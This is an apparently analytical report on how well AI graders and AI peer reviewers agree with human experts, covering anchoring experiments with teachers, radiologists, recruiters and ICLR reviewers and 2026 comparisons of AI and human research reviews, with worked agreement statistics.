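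The AI grader matched the tutors well on total scores, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88. On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.73 for language use to 0.53 for content. The tutors agreed with each other at 0.80 on content. Although the two measures differ somewhat, the gap suggests that the AI grader was worse at judging what an essay argued than how well the writer used English. High agreement on total scores can hide this because errors on different criteria partly cancel out.

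Bai and colleagues checked the AI's grading only on essays. The tutors' grades are good evidence of how well it graded those, but not of how well it judged the rubrics that 36 other participants had designed. Someone who scores essays well with a rubric may not know how to design one.

At the tutors' rate, two human ratings of all 192 essays would have cost about $450, less than the roughly $750 paid to the 48 people who wrote them, so cost was a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Researchers who plan to use an AI grader to save money should first get a quote for human grading, at least for the final results. For rubrics, teachers who design exams might have been a workable substitute if the researchers had reported that they were a weaker match.

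The schemes differ so much in what they ask of experts that the measures of quality in this table are not comparable from row to row:

| Scheme | Who checks | Reward | Scale | Known quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Spatula Project | Volunteer experts | No fee mentioned | About 500 papers scanned by early 2025 | About 10% false alarms |
| YesNoError | Human checkers, for a minority of flags | Planned payment in cryptocurrency | 40,318 papers scanned, 1,333 flagged | Most flags unchecked in early 2025 |
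| ERROR | Invited reviewers | 250 to 2,500 Swiss francs | One review complete and 12 under way in 2024 | One review found errors, but the journal issued no correction |
| The Unjournal | Selected researchers | $200 to $400 per evaluation | Evaluators chosen paper by paper | Evaluations are public, so readers can judge them |
| GPQA | Experts and skilled outsiders | Fees and bonuses for correct answers | 448 questions | Experts answered 65% correctly |
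| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert reviewers | $500,000 in prizes for question writers | 2,500 questions | About 29% of chemistry and biology answers conflicted with research |
| Mercor | Contractors | About $105 an hour on average | 30,000 contractors | Supervisors approve or reject the work |
| iRULER | Two English tutors | $70.50 each | 96 essays | Alpha of 0.96 between tutors on total scores |

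## Experiments on how people check a judgement the AI has already made

If a specialist would have scored an answer 5 out of 10 but writes 8 because the AI grader did, her score adds nothing to the grader's. Experiments can measure how often this happens by controlling what specialists see and when.

### Blind, AI first, or AI afterwards

The simplest experiment splits the specialists at random. Some mark the exam answers blind, and the others mark the same answers with the AI grader's mark on the screen (the AI-first condition). If the AI-first marks are closer to the AI's, the display caused the difference. The experiment needs many specialists because they vary in how strict they are.

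A crossover experiment needs fewer specialists because each one serves as her own comparison, marking every answer both with and without seeing the AI's mark, several weeks apart. She may still remember the AI's mark from the first round.

The department can also ask her for a blind mark, then show her the AI's mark and let her revise her own. This way, the department keeps her blind mark and can see which marks she changes. But a second look may improve a mark even without AI, so a fair test needs another group that can also revise its marks but never sees the AI's.

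Moving towards the AI's mark is sensible if the AI is right, so the experimenter also needs answers whose correct marks are known. The experimenter can measure the AI's influence directly by showing specialists different AI marks for the same answer. For example, some specialists might see an AI mark of 5 for an answer that deserves 7, while others see 9. If the first group then gives it 6 on average and the second gives it 8, their marks differ by half as much as the AI marks they saw.

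### How copying raises agreement and hides errors

Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 exam answers as correct or wrong and gets 800 of them right. A specialist working blind would be right on 90% of the answers, whether or not the AI is. Now suppose she sees the AI's marks and adopts them on 40% of the answers, picked at random, without reading:

| Per 1,000 answers | Blind | Copying 40% |
|---|---|---|
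| Specialist agrees with the AI | 740 | 844 |
| AI errors she finds (out of 200) | 180 | 108 |
| Correct AI marks she wrongly changes | 80 | 48 |
| Her own marks that are right | 900 | 860 |

Agreement rises by about 10 percentage points while the number of errors she finds falls by 40%. The AI grader looks better although it hasn't changed, and the specialist's own marks have got worse. In general, if c is the share she copies,

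agreement = c + (1 − c) × blind agreement

errors found = (1 − c) × errors found when blind

The loss is smaller if she copies only on easy answers, where the AI is rarely wrong.

A high agreement rate from an AI-first scheme is therefore hard to interpret. FeedbackWriter, a tool for marking student essays, suggests rubric judgements and comments that teaching assistants can keep, edit or discard. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that the assistants agreed with 88% of the tool's rubric judgements. That rate is consistent with 88% blind agreement and no copying, or with 80% blind agreement and copying on 40% of the judgements. In the trial of 354 students, those who received AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better than those who received feedback from humans alone, a gain comparable to moving a student from the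 50th to the 70th percentile. Feedback can be that useful even if the assistants let some wrong judgements through.

### Teachers who see a wrong mark

Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist at Monash University, told PsyPost that she and her colleagues wanted to test the usual reassurance about AI, "don't worry, a human will check its work". In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. The score was randomly labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The researchers then measured how far each expert's revised mark remained from the fair one.

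Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a score was too harsh, the gap remaining between the teachers' mark and the fair mark was 22% larger if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. For example, if teachers left a student 5 points short of the fair mark when they thought a colleague had set the score, they would have left the student 6.1 points short when they thought an AI had.

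This is good evidence that the label matters, because the work and the score were otherwise the same. But every teacher saw a wrong score, so the 22% measures only the added effect of the AI label. It excludes the effect of seeing any score at all, and measuring that would require a group that marked without seeing one. The 22% also applies only to harsh scores, so the headline about trusting AI more than humans is too broad. Still, harsh errors matter most to students on the edge of failing, so a department could have specialists re-mark the AI grader's narrow fails without seeing its scores.

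Other researchers have registered similar trials. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* is a planned trial in which 600 participants would re-grade a hypothetical answer after a human or an AI has graded it, which would come close to repeating the Greek comparison. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* adds the missing control group by randomly assigning school teachers to receive no AI input, a suggested grade, or a suggested grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. The survey takes about nine minutes, so even a clear result might not apply to someone marking real exams for hours.

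Studies of real marking tend to report speed and consistency. In *AI augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, assessors who marked trainee teachers' portfolios with AI support took less time, felt less burdened and were more consistent. Greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy, because assessors who rely on the same AI will often agree with one another. Two specialists who are each right 90% of the time, and make mistakes independently, agree on 82% of answers. If both copy the AI from the table on the same 40% of answers, they agree on 89%, but each is right only 86% of the time.

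### Radiologists with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that reads a chest X-ray and gives a probability for each of several conditions. It gave no reasons and couldn't answer questions, so the results are about people working with that kind of AI.

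The researchers combined three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read some patients with the AI's predictions and different patients without them. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, the remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers also varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They measured accuracy as closeness to the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

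The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have benefited from it. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they came no closer to the expert panel. This would mislead a department that uses weighted kappa to measure agreement with the AI. If every gap between a specialist's mark and the AI's shrank by 18%, the average squared gap would fall by a third. A kappa of 0.60 would then rise to about 0.73 without any gain in accuracy, assuming that the gap expected by chance stayed the same.

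The radiologists took about 4% longer with AI assistance, so they weren't simply skipping the work. The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Assistance helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and it hurt when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own and hurt those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the patient didn't have the condition.

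Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. The model behind this finding is

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from her own reading)

A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's assessment with her own reading has b and d equal to 1, and she counts as evidence from the AI only the information that her own reading lacks.

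For example, a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 70%. The AI also gives 70%, but because of the same shadow, so its prediction adds no new evidence and she should stay at 70%. If the probability was 50% before the X-ray and she treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence, her odds go from 7:3 to 49:9, or 84%. Even if she gives the AI's evidence only half its weight, she reaches about 78%. The same error could happen in grading. An AI grader and a specialist may both count a student's unusual notation against a chemistry answer. If the specialist then treats the AI's grade as separate evidence, she fails the answer with more confidence than the chemistry justifies.

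Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Clinical history, by contrast, brought radiologists about 4% closer to the expert panel. This modest gain suggests that a department should give specialists any relevant material that the AI grader didn't receive.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

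Radiologists could judge how good the AI was on a given day only from its record. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths.

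The recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three levels of AI advice, which was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The 75% and 85% versions came from algorithms that software engineers had written for a 2020 study, well before today's chatbots. Recruiters knew the accuracy of their AI and practised with it on eight applications, getting feedback after each. They then judged 32 more without feedback. After dropping 19 people who failed an attention check, the estimates were:

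| AI advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Right over 99% of the time | 19 seconds | 85% |

The results are better described as the weaker AI slowing recruiters down than as good AI letting people "fall asleep at the wheel", which is Dell'Acqua's interpretation. The difference in time between the 75% and 85% groups is large and very unlikely to be chance, but recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with none. Recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more sections of each CV, so they spent most of the extra ten seconds on the same information.

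The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The 75% and 85% groups differed in accuracy by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (P = .52). The group with the weaker AI scored higher on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant (P = .05 or .06, depending on the controls). Recruiters with more hiring experience seemed to benefit more from the weaker AI, though there were too few in each group to be sure.

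Recruiters working with the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, though copying it every time would have made them right 85% of the time. Inattention can't explain this gap, because they followed only about three-quarters of the AI's recommendations and often overruled it when it was right. Even with advice that was almost never wrong, recruiters rejected about one recommendation in seven. An employer that only wants good hiring decisions would do better to use the 85% accurate AI alone than to make it less accurate so that recruiters pay attention.

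For validation, though, the department cares about the overrulings. If a specialist overrules a good AI grader at random, her changes will look like errors she found in its marking. Someone therefore has to recheck samples of both the marks she changed and the marks she confirmed.

### AI comments on human reviews at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested having AI check human reviewers' work at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 peer reviews to get AI comments. About an hour after a reviewer submitted her review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. It wasn't shown her scores and didn't suggest new criticisms, and she was free to ignore its comments.

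The system commented on 18,946 of the selected reviews. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison leaves out 3,521 selected reviews that got no comments, mostly because the AI found nothing to fix, so it slightly overstates the difference. Counting all of those as unrevised lowers the rate to 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

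The revisions made reviews clearer and more specific. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from cases where the reviewer had received three or four comments and incorporated more than 60% of them, so the 89% applies to reviewers who took most of the advice. Across everyone selected for feedback, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

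One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table of Llama 2 results, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. The new question is more precise, but the reviewer didn't accept the existing results as an answer.

The AI feedback hardly changed reviewers' verdicts. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores was the same in both groups. Papers whose reviews received AI feedback were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference could be due to chance. These results are reassuring about anchoring. The reviewers had already formed their own judgement, and the AI gave them no score to copy. The trial didn't test whether the revised criticisms were more often correct.

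### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Having experts record their own judgement before they see the AI's is the safest way to measure an AI grader, but it may not improve the final mark. In the two radiology designs where people read the same patients with and without the AI, its predictions still worsened the performance of those who had been confident without it.

A department that can't afford blind marks for everything could collect them for a random sample and show specialists the AI's marks for the rest. Comparing the two agreement rates gives a rough estimate of copying:

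c = (AI-first agreement − blind agreement) / (1 − blind agreement)

The figures from the table of 1,000 answers give (0.844 − 0.74) / 0.26, or 40%. Some of that 40% could be specialists sensibly accepting a correction, so it is a warning rather than proof of carelessness. If the department has already shown specialists the AI's marks, it may be able to start again after a break. Radiologists moved towards predictions they could see, but showed no sign of moving towards predictions they had seen in a session at least two weeks earlier.

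Planted errors are a proven way to measure how well people check, and the Greek experiment relied on them almost entirely. They may also make people more careful, but the evidence is indirect. The recruiters slowed down when the advice was wrong 25% of the time instead of 15%. To raise the error rate that a specialist sees by the same amount, a department would have to plant errors in about 12% of the items. But the recruiters' extra time didn't clearly lead to more correct decisions, so a department should measure how many planted errors its specialists catch rather than how long they spend checking.

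Evidence from ICLR suggests that requiring a reason leads to better explanations. Reviewers there wrote more specific criticisms when the AI asked them to, and specific criticisms are easier for someone else to check. Their scores barely changed, however, so there is little sign that writing more clearly led them to reconsider their verdicts. A specialist could also copy the AI grader's explanation instead of writing her own, unless she has to give her reason before seeing it.

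Showing specialists the AI's uncertainty would tell them where to look, but it can also mislead them. The radiologists saw probabilities throughout, and the middling ones made their assessments worse. Most patients didn't have the condition in question, so a prediction of 50% could lead a radiologist away from a correct view that it was unlikely. Clearly labelled confidence can also be a problem, since people in an earlier experiment put in less effort when they saw confident predictions. Some exam systems use the uncertainty to decide who marks an answer, which avoids showing it to the specialist.

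The AI can also help experts read the work without showing them a mark. In pilots at the University of Zurich, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet highlighted relevant content in exam answers and sorted the answers, while lecturers set the marks. Lecturers particularly liked the highlighting, and four of the five interviewed said they would definitely use such a tool. The pilots didn't compare these marks with blind ones. Highlighting could lead a lecturer to miss a mistake in the unhighlighted text, and if the order reflects the AI's estimate of quality, an answer's position roughly reveals that estimate.

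Money and training did little for the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some of them a chance to win $120 based on their accuracy, but the effects of AI assistance weren't significantly different from those for radiologists without the offer. All the radiologists had also read about the AI's accuracy, seen 50 worked examples and passed a comprehension test. A bonus can motivate a radiologist to try harder, but it won't help her recognise that the AI's opinion is based on the same evidence in the image as her own. It might do more for a specialist who isn't reading the material at all, as long as the AI grader makes enough errors for an audit to detect this.

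Having to answer to a colleague may affect people differently from a bonus, but none of these experiments randomly assigned who had to do so. At ICLR, both the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the AI's comments. If reviewers realised this, some may have revised their reviews because they thought the chairs were watching, and the trial can't separate that effect from how useful the comments were.

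## Agreement between AI graders and experts on the quality of research

There is no answer key for the quality of a research paper, so an AI grader can only be compared with experts, who often disagree among themselves. In 2026 researchers compared an AI's scores with experts' scores, asked editors which of two reviews they preferred, and asked scientists whether an AI's criticisms were correct. AI did well on all three tests, but doing well on one is weak evidence that it would do well on the others.

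### GPT-5 Pro and The Unjournal's evaluators

For *Just Ask the Model* (2026), Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues worked with The Unjournal, which pays its evaluators a few hundred dollars per paper. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro the evaluators' rubric and had it rate economics and social science papers in a single pass, without web searches. The model and the evaluators scored papers from 0 to 100, overall and on six narrower criteria, and 45 papers had scores from both.

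The evaluators' overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with one another. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.66, so their true level of agreement, which is the benchmark for the AI, could be anything from very weak to fairly strong. GPT-5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the evaluators' average.

An average is easier to match than one person's score, so Klotzbücher and colleagues adjust the 0.52 downwards. If k is the number of experts behind each average and r is the correlation between two experts, the correlation with a single expert is roughly

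correlation with the average × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

With 1.9 evaluators per paper and r = 0.43, this gives 0.44, practically the same as the correlation between two evaluators.

In a chart in the same draft, the correlation between evaluators is 0.38. The 0.43 comes from 37 papers and the 0.38 from 45 pairs of evaluators, with three pairs for each paper that had three evaluators. Both counts could come from the same papers if 33 had two evaluators and four had three. GPT-5 Pro appears to agree with an expert about as well as a second expert does if the higher figure is used, and slightly better if the lower one is, but the sampling error is much larger than the difference.

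The type of correlation matters more. Pearson correlation, which unlike Spearman takes account of how far apart the scores are, is 0.57 between two evaluators but only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the evaluators, even before any downward adjustment. A few papers that the model and the evaluators scored very differently could explain the gap, and with such a small sample it could be due to chance. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that GPT-5 Pro is as good as another expert at judging how much better one paper is than another.

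GPT-5 Pro also gave higher scores, averaging 80.6 overall compared with the evaluators' 74.2. A funder could correct for that by subtracting 6.4 points. But when the evaluators rated a paper very high or very low, GPT-5 Pro usually gave it a less extreme score. That would be harder to correct, and it obscures the distinctions a funder needs to find exceptional papers.

Agreement varied a lot by criterion. The adjusted column in this table applies the formula above to each row:

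| Criterion | Two evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and the evaluators' average | Adjusted to one evaluator | GPT-5 Pro's average score minus the evaluators' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | +4.5 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 | +9.6 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 | +7.9 |
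| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 | +6.1 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −17.0 |

The evaluators did not agree at all on open science, which covers practices such as sharing data. This is surprising because it should be easier to check whether authors have posted their data than to judge whether they have advanced knowledge. Some evaluators may have applied a stricter standard than others, or not checked. GPT-5 Pro's scores were 17 points lower than the evaluators' scores, which are too unreliable to show who was closer to the truth.

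GPT-5 Pro's ratings of how much papers advance knowledge agreed with a single evaluator's ratings about twice as well as another evaluator's did. But with only 37 papers, the correlation of 0.18 between evaluators has a confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.48, so the difference may be due to chance.

Klotzbücher and colleagues also compared the written critiques. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, judge what share of the experts' concerns GPT-5 Pro had raised and what share of GPT-5 Pro's concerns the experts had raised. Both shares varied widely from paper to paper. The researchers were still checking GPT-5.2 Pro's matches by hand, though early results agreed with them. A bigger problem is that a correct criticism counts against GPT-5 Pro if no expert raised it.

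### What it means to match a noisy expert

Suppose experts look at pairs of papers and say which is better. Any two experts agree on 58% of the pairs, and an AI grader agrees with each expert on 68%. The AI can easily agree with experts more often than they agree with one another if it makes fewer random mistakes than they do.

One explanation is that the AI is very accurate. If each expert picks the better paper 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two experts agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. An AI that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the experts', agrees with each expert on 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of pairs.

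The other explanation is that the AI has learnt what experts like. Suppose one paper in each pair uses a more fashionable method, 70% of experts prefer that paper, and the AI picks it 95% of the time. The agreement figures are again 58% and 68%, even if the fashionable method has nothing to do with quality.

Adding more experts of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because it would only measure the majority's opinion more precisely. The comparison needs to include papers whose faults are known independently of the experts, such as papers with planted errors or results that later failed to replicate. Without such papers, an AI's agreement with an expert is good evidence only that it can predict what another expert would say. That may be enough for a journal that just wants a third opinion, but not for one that wants to catch faults its experts miss.

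A model can also predict experts' evaluations more easily if they were in its training data. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, and Klotzbücher and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 Pro's training data may have included parts of the papers or discussions of them. They instructed the model not to use prior knowledge of the authors or the publication history, but a model may not be able to follow that instruction reliably. Testing it on papers that The Unjournal evaluates after the model's training ends would remove most of this problem.

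### Which review do editors prefer?

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared whole AI and human reviews. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that has outside experts comment on a paper before its author submits it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers. rapidPeer pays the reviewers well and tells them that good work will probably bring them another paid review. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

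King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, so he had good reason to hope that the human reviews would be better than the AI ones. He says in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* that he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude reviewed each paper twice, once with only the anonymised paper and rapidPeer's instructions to reviewers, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the human and AI reviews in pairs. Because AI models can favour whichever text comes first, it judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead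 both times.

In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that one review in each came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%).

The 30 judgements cover only ten pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent judgements would be. If one human review was unusually poor, all three editors probably noticed. The human reviews got four votes in total, and a majority takes two, so the AI review won the majority in at least eight pairs. If the two kinds of review were equally good, AI would win eight or more pairs about 5% of the time and all ten about 0.1% of the time.

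Ten pairs are therefore reasonable evidence that these editors prefer the AI reviews on average. They are too few to tell whether the editors would prefer the AI review 70% or 95% of the time, or whether AI does as well on qualitative studies as on statistical ones. Three other editors might also have different preferences.

The editors' votes also can't show that GPT-5.5 is a good judge. It agreed with them 87% of the time, but so would a program that always chose the AI review. Because GPT-5.5 never chose a human review, its Cohen's kappa with the editors is zero. To test whether GPT-5.5 can recognise a better human review, the researchers would have to include pairs where the human review is clearly better, for example by pairing a strong human review with a deliberately weakened AI review.

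A judge may also favor a review because it looks thorough. GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the two reviews alone, so it couldn't check their criticisms against the paper. Dolan reports that when GPT-5.5 was later given the manuscript as well, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. Turner adds that the AI reviews kept their lead in comparisons between reviews of similar length, and when the human reviews had been rewritten in the AI's style. Length and polish are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But these checks also relied on an AI judge, whose criteria for what matters in a paper may resemble Claude's.

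The criteria may have helped the AI too. Times Higher Education reports that the human and AI judges used rapidPeer's criteria, and rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive. A reviewer who spends two pages explaining one fatal flaw might help the author more than a list of 20 suggestions would, but could easily score worse on framing, figures and sources.

Other comparisons from 2026 had mixed results. Dolan describes a comparison covering 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The rapidPeer comparison used a recent AI model and reviewers who were better paid than those at most journals, so it is stronger evidence about what AI could do in late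 2026, but it is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

### Whether the criticisms are correct

In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists rated each criticism of papers in their own subfield, whereas an editor can prefer a review that contains false criticisms, especially if the paper is outside her field. A criticism was "fully positive" if a scientist judged it correct, significant and well supported. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were fully positive, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer whom the scientist considered the best on that paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 53.1% and 50.2%, too close to 48.2% to tell whether they did better than the best human reviewer.

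GPT-5.2 leads mainly because its correct criticisms were more often significant than those of the best human reviewer, even though a smaller share of its criticisms was correct (86.2% compared with 92.3%).

A percentage also favours a short list. Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five points and to leave out minor ones. The human reviewers had no such limit, and many listed typos and small clarifications along with their main objections. The number of useful criticisms per review gives a different picture:

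| Average per review | Best human reviewer | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| Fully positive | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Incorrect | 0.7 | 0.5 |

These averages are the study's totals divided by the 109 times a scientist rated a paper's reviews. An author would get about twice as many useful points from the best human review, but would also have to read more minor ones. GPT-5.2 might have found more if allowed a longer list.

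The scientists also compared the reviews as a whole, and judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human one 48.6% of the time. That is still impressive, because the best of up to three human reviews is hard to match. But it doesn't support the claim that GPT-5.2 beats the best human reviewer, which the 60.0% might suggest. The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, which may have influenced them in either direction.

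### The cost of expert ratings, and a cheaper substitute

Kim and colleagues recruited scientists by cold email. Interested scientists chose suitable papers from a list of ten and had at least a month to finish. Kim and colleagues don't mention a fee when describing the recruitment. The study has 57 authors, including people at the Florida Museum of Natural History and the Montreal Heart Institute, so co-authorship was probably the reward for many of the scientists. Offering co-authorship is a cheap way to get skilled work, but a chemistry department checking its exam marks can't do that.

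The scientists spent 469 hours in total, which is 5.7 hours per paper, or about $570 at $100 an hour. Of the 82 papers, 27 had two raters, so one scientist needed about 4.3 hours for a paper and 7.3 minutes for each judgement. The nine and a half minutes per criticism in the study's totals includes the second ratings. Kim and colleagues elsewhere give an average of about three hours per paper, which would add up to only 327 hours. An organiser who quotes a time in an invitation should probably use 4.3 hours.

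Kim and colleagues tested whether AI could rate the criticisms, so that scientists would not have to repeat this work for every new model. On the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists about correctness 87.9% of the time, while the scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. On significance and evidence, its agreement with the scientists was within about three percentage points of their agreement with each other. By the usual standard, the AI rater is about as good as another scientist.

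But the AI ratings give a very different picture of how good the AI reviewers are:

| Fully positive criticisms | Rated by scientists | Rated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The AI ratings cover 78 of the 82 papers, and the reviews came from a later version of the software, but Kim and colleagues say the update did not affect how the reviewers behaved. A more likely explanation is that the AI rater is too lenient. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms among its faults. It also seems much more lenient towards some models than others, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct the ratings.

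A rater can be this lenient and still agree with the scientists, because the scientists marked nearly nine in ten criticisms as correct. Anyone who marked every criticism correct without reading it would have agreed with a scientist about 89% of the time, more often than a second scientist did. Cohen's kappa between the scientists was only 0.28 for correctness. They chose the same one of three significance levels only 60% of the time, so a lenient rater could easily go unnoticed there too.

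Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82 for correctness. When almost all the ratings are the same, the estimate of chance agreement is low under AC1 but high under kappa. AC1 is a fair summary of how often the scientists gave the same answer, but kappa is more useful for judging whether they could identify incorrect criticisms. On the human reviewers' criticisms, kappa was just 0.12.

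### Field norms and shared mistakes

King and Worthington also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. The AI reviews had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims, and no invented sources. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose best human reviewers were correct more often than any of the AI reviewers. But King and Worthington used a newer model, and social scientists' papers may be easier for it to review than physics or biology papers. The two studies also count different things as mistakes.

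In one example from Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The paper did correct it, with an equation and seven lines of explanation. Checking the manuscript would have exposed the mistake.

In the other example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The detail was missing, so the criticism would pass a check against the manuscript, and an editor from another field might well admire it. But a physicist explained that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. A reformer could still argue that GPT-5.2 was right and that physicists ought to publish more, so the expert's verdict is partly a judgement about how the field should work.

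Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 recurring types. The most common was that the reviewers missed the norms of a field (54 of the 260 comments on weaknesses), followed by excessive demands (46) and saying that something was missing when it was in the paper (37). The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for their attention to statistics and for reading the authors' code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had used the code to check an equation, and admitted to rarely doing so because it takes too long.

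Different AI reviewers also tend to raise the same points. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. This method exaggerates the gap because the AI reviewers listed fewer criticisms. Two reviewers who share two points would match in 12.5% of pairs if each listed four points (2 of 16), but in only 2.5% if each listed nine (2 of 81).

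The overlap still appears to be real. In 28 comments, the scientists complained that the AI reviewers repeated one another, and three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points. They commented on 83% of the same parts of the papers, but often with a different objection. A journal that replaced three human reviewers with three AI reviewers would therefore lose about half of the human criticisms. An editor should also give less weight to an objection raised by all three AI reviewers than to one that three people reached separately.

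About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were points that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct.

### What happens to the paper afterwards

None of these studies measured whether the reviews led to better research, and King and Worthington say they did not measure whether revisions improved the papers. An author may ignore an excellent review, or spend a month addressing a correct criticism that makes little difference to the conclusions.

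Researchers can compare AI scores with the rank of the journals that later publish the papers, although journal rank mostly reflects the opinions of other reviewers and editors. QED Science, a company behind an AI tool that reviews biology preprints, made this comparison for almost 3,000 preprints and found a positive correlation, The Scientist reports. The company then picked out pairs in which one paper had a high AI score but appeared in a low-ranking journal, and the other had a low score but appeared in a high-ranking journal. Experts, who were told not to look up where the papers had appeared, agreed with the AI score 75% of the time.

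This is some evidence that the score is better than journal rank when the two conflict. The company chose only conflicting pairs, so the result doesn't mean that the score picks the better paper 75% of the time in general. The company also has an interest in the result, which it published in its own white paper. The experts gave a first opinion of each paper, so the test didn't show whether the findings held up.

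Journal-tier forecasts have a similar limit. The Unjournal asks its evaluators to predict what level of journal will publish a paper, and Klotzbücher and colleagues plan to compare human and AI predictions with where the papers are published. This will test how well humans and AI predict journals' decisions. If journals favour famous authors or surprising results, accurate forecasters will favour them too.

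Revisions show more directly whether a review helped improve a paper. The Unjournal tracked 57 of its evaluations and found that authors formally responded in writing to 16, and that at least five papers showed clear evidence of substantial revision. It could randomly assign authors an AI or a human review, then have experts compare the drafts from before and after without knowing which was which. Substantial revisions seem to be uncommon, so the experiment would need several hundred papers.

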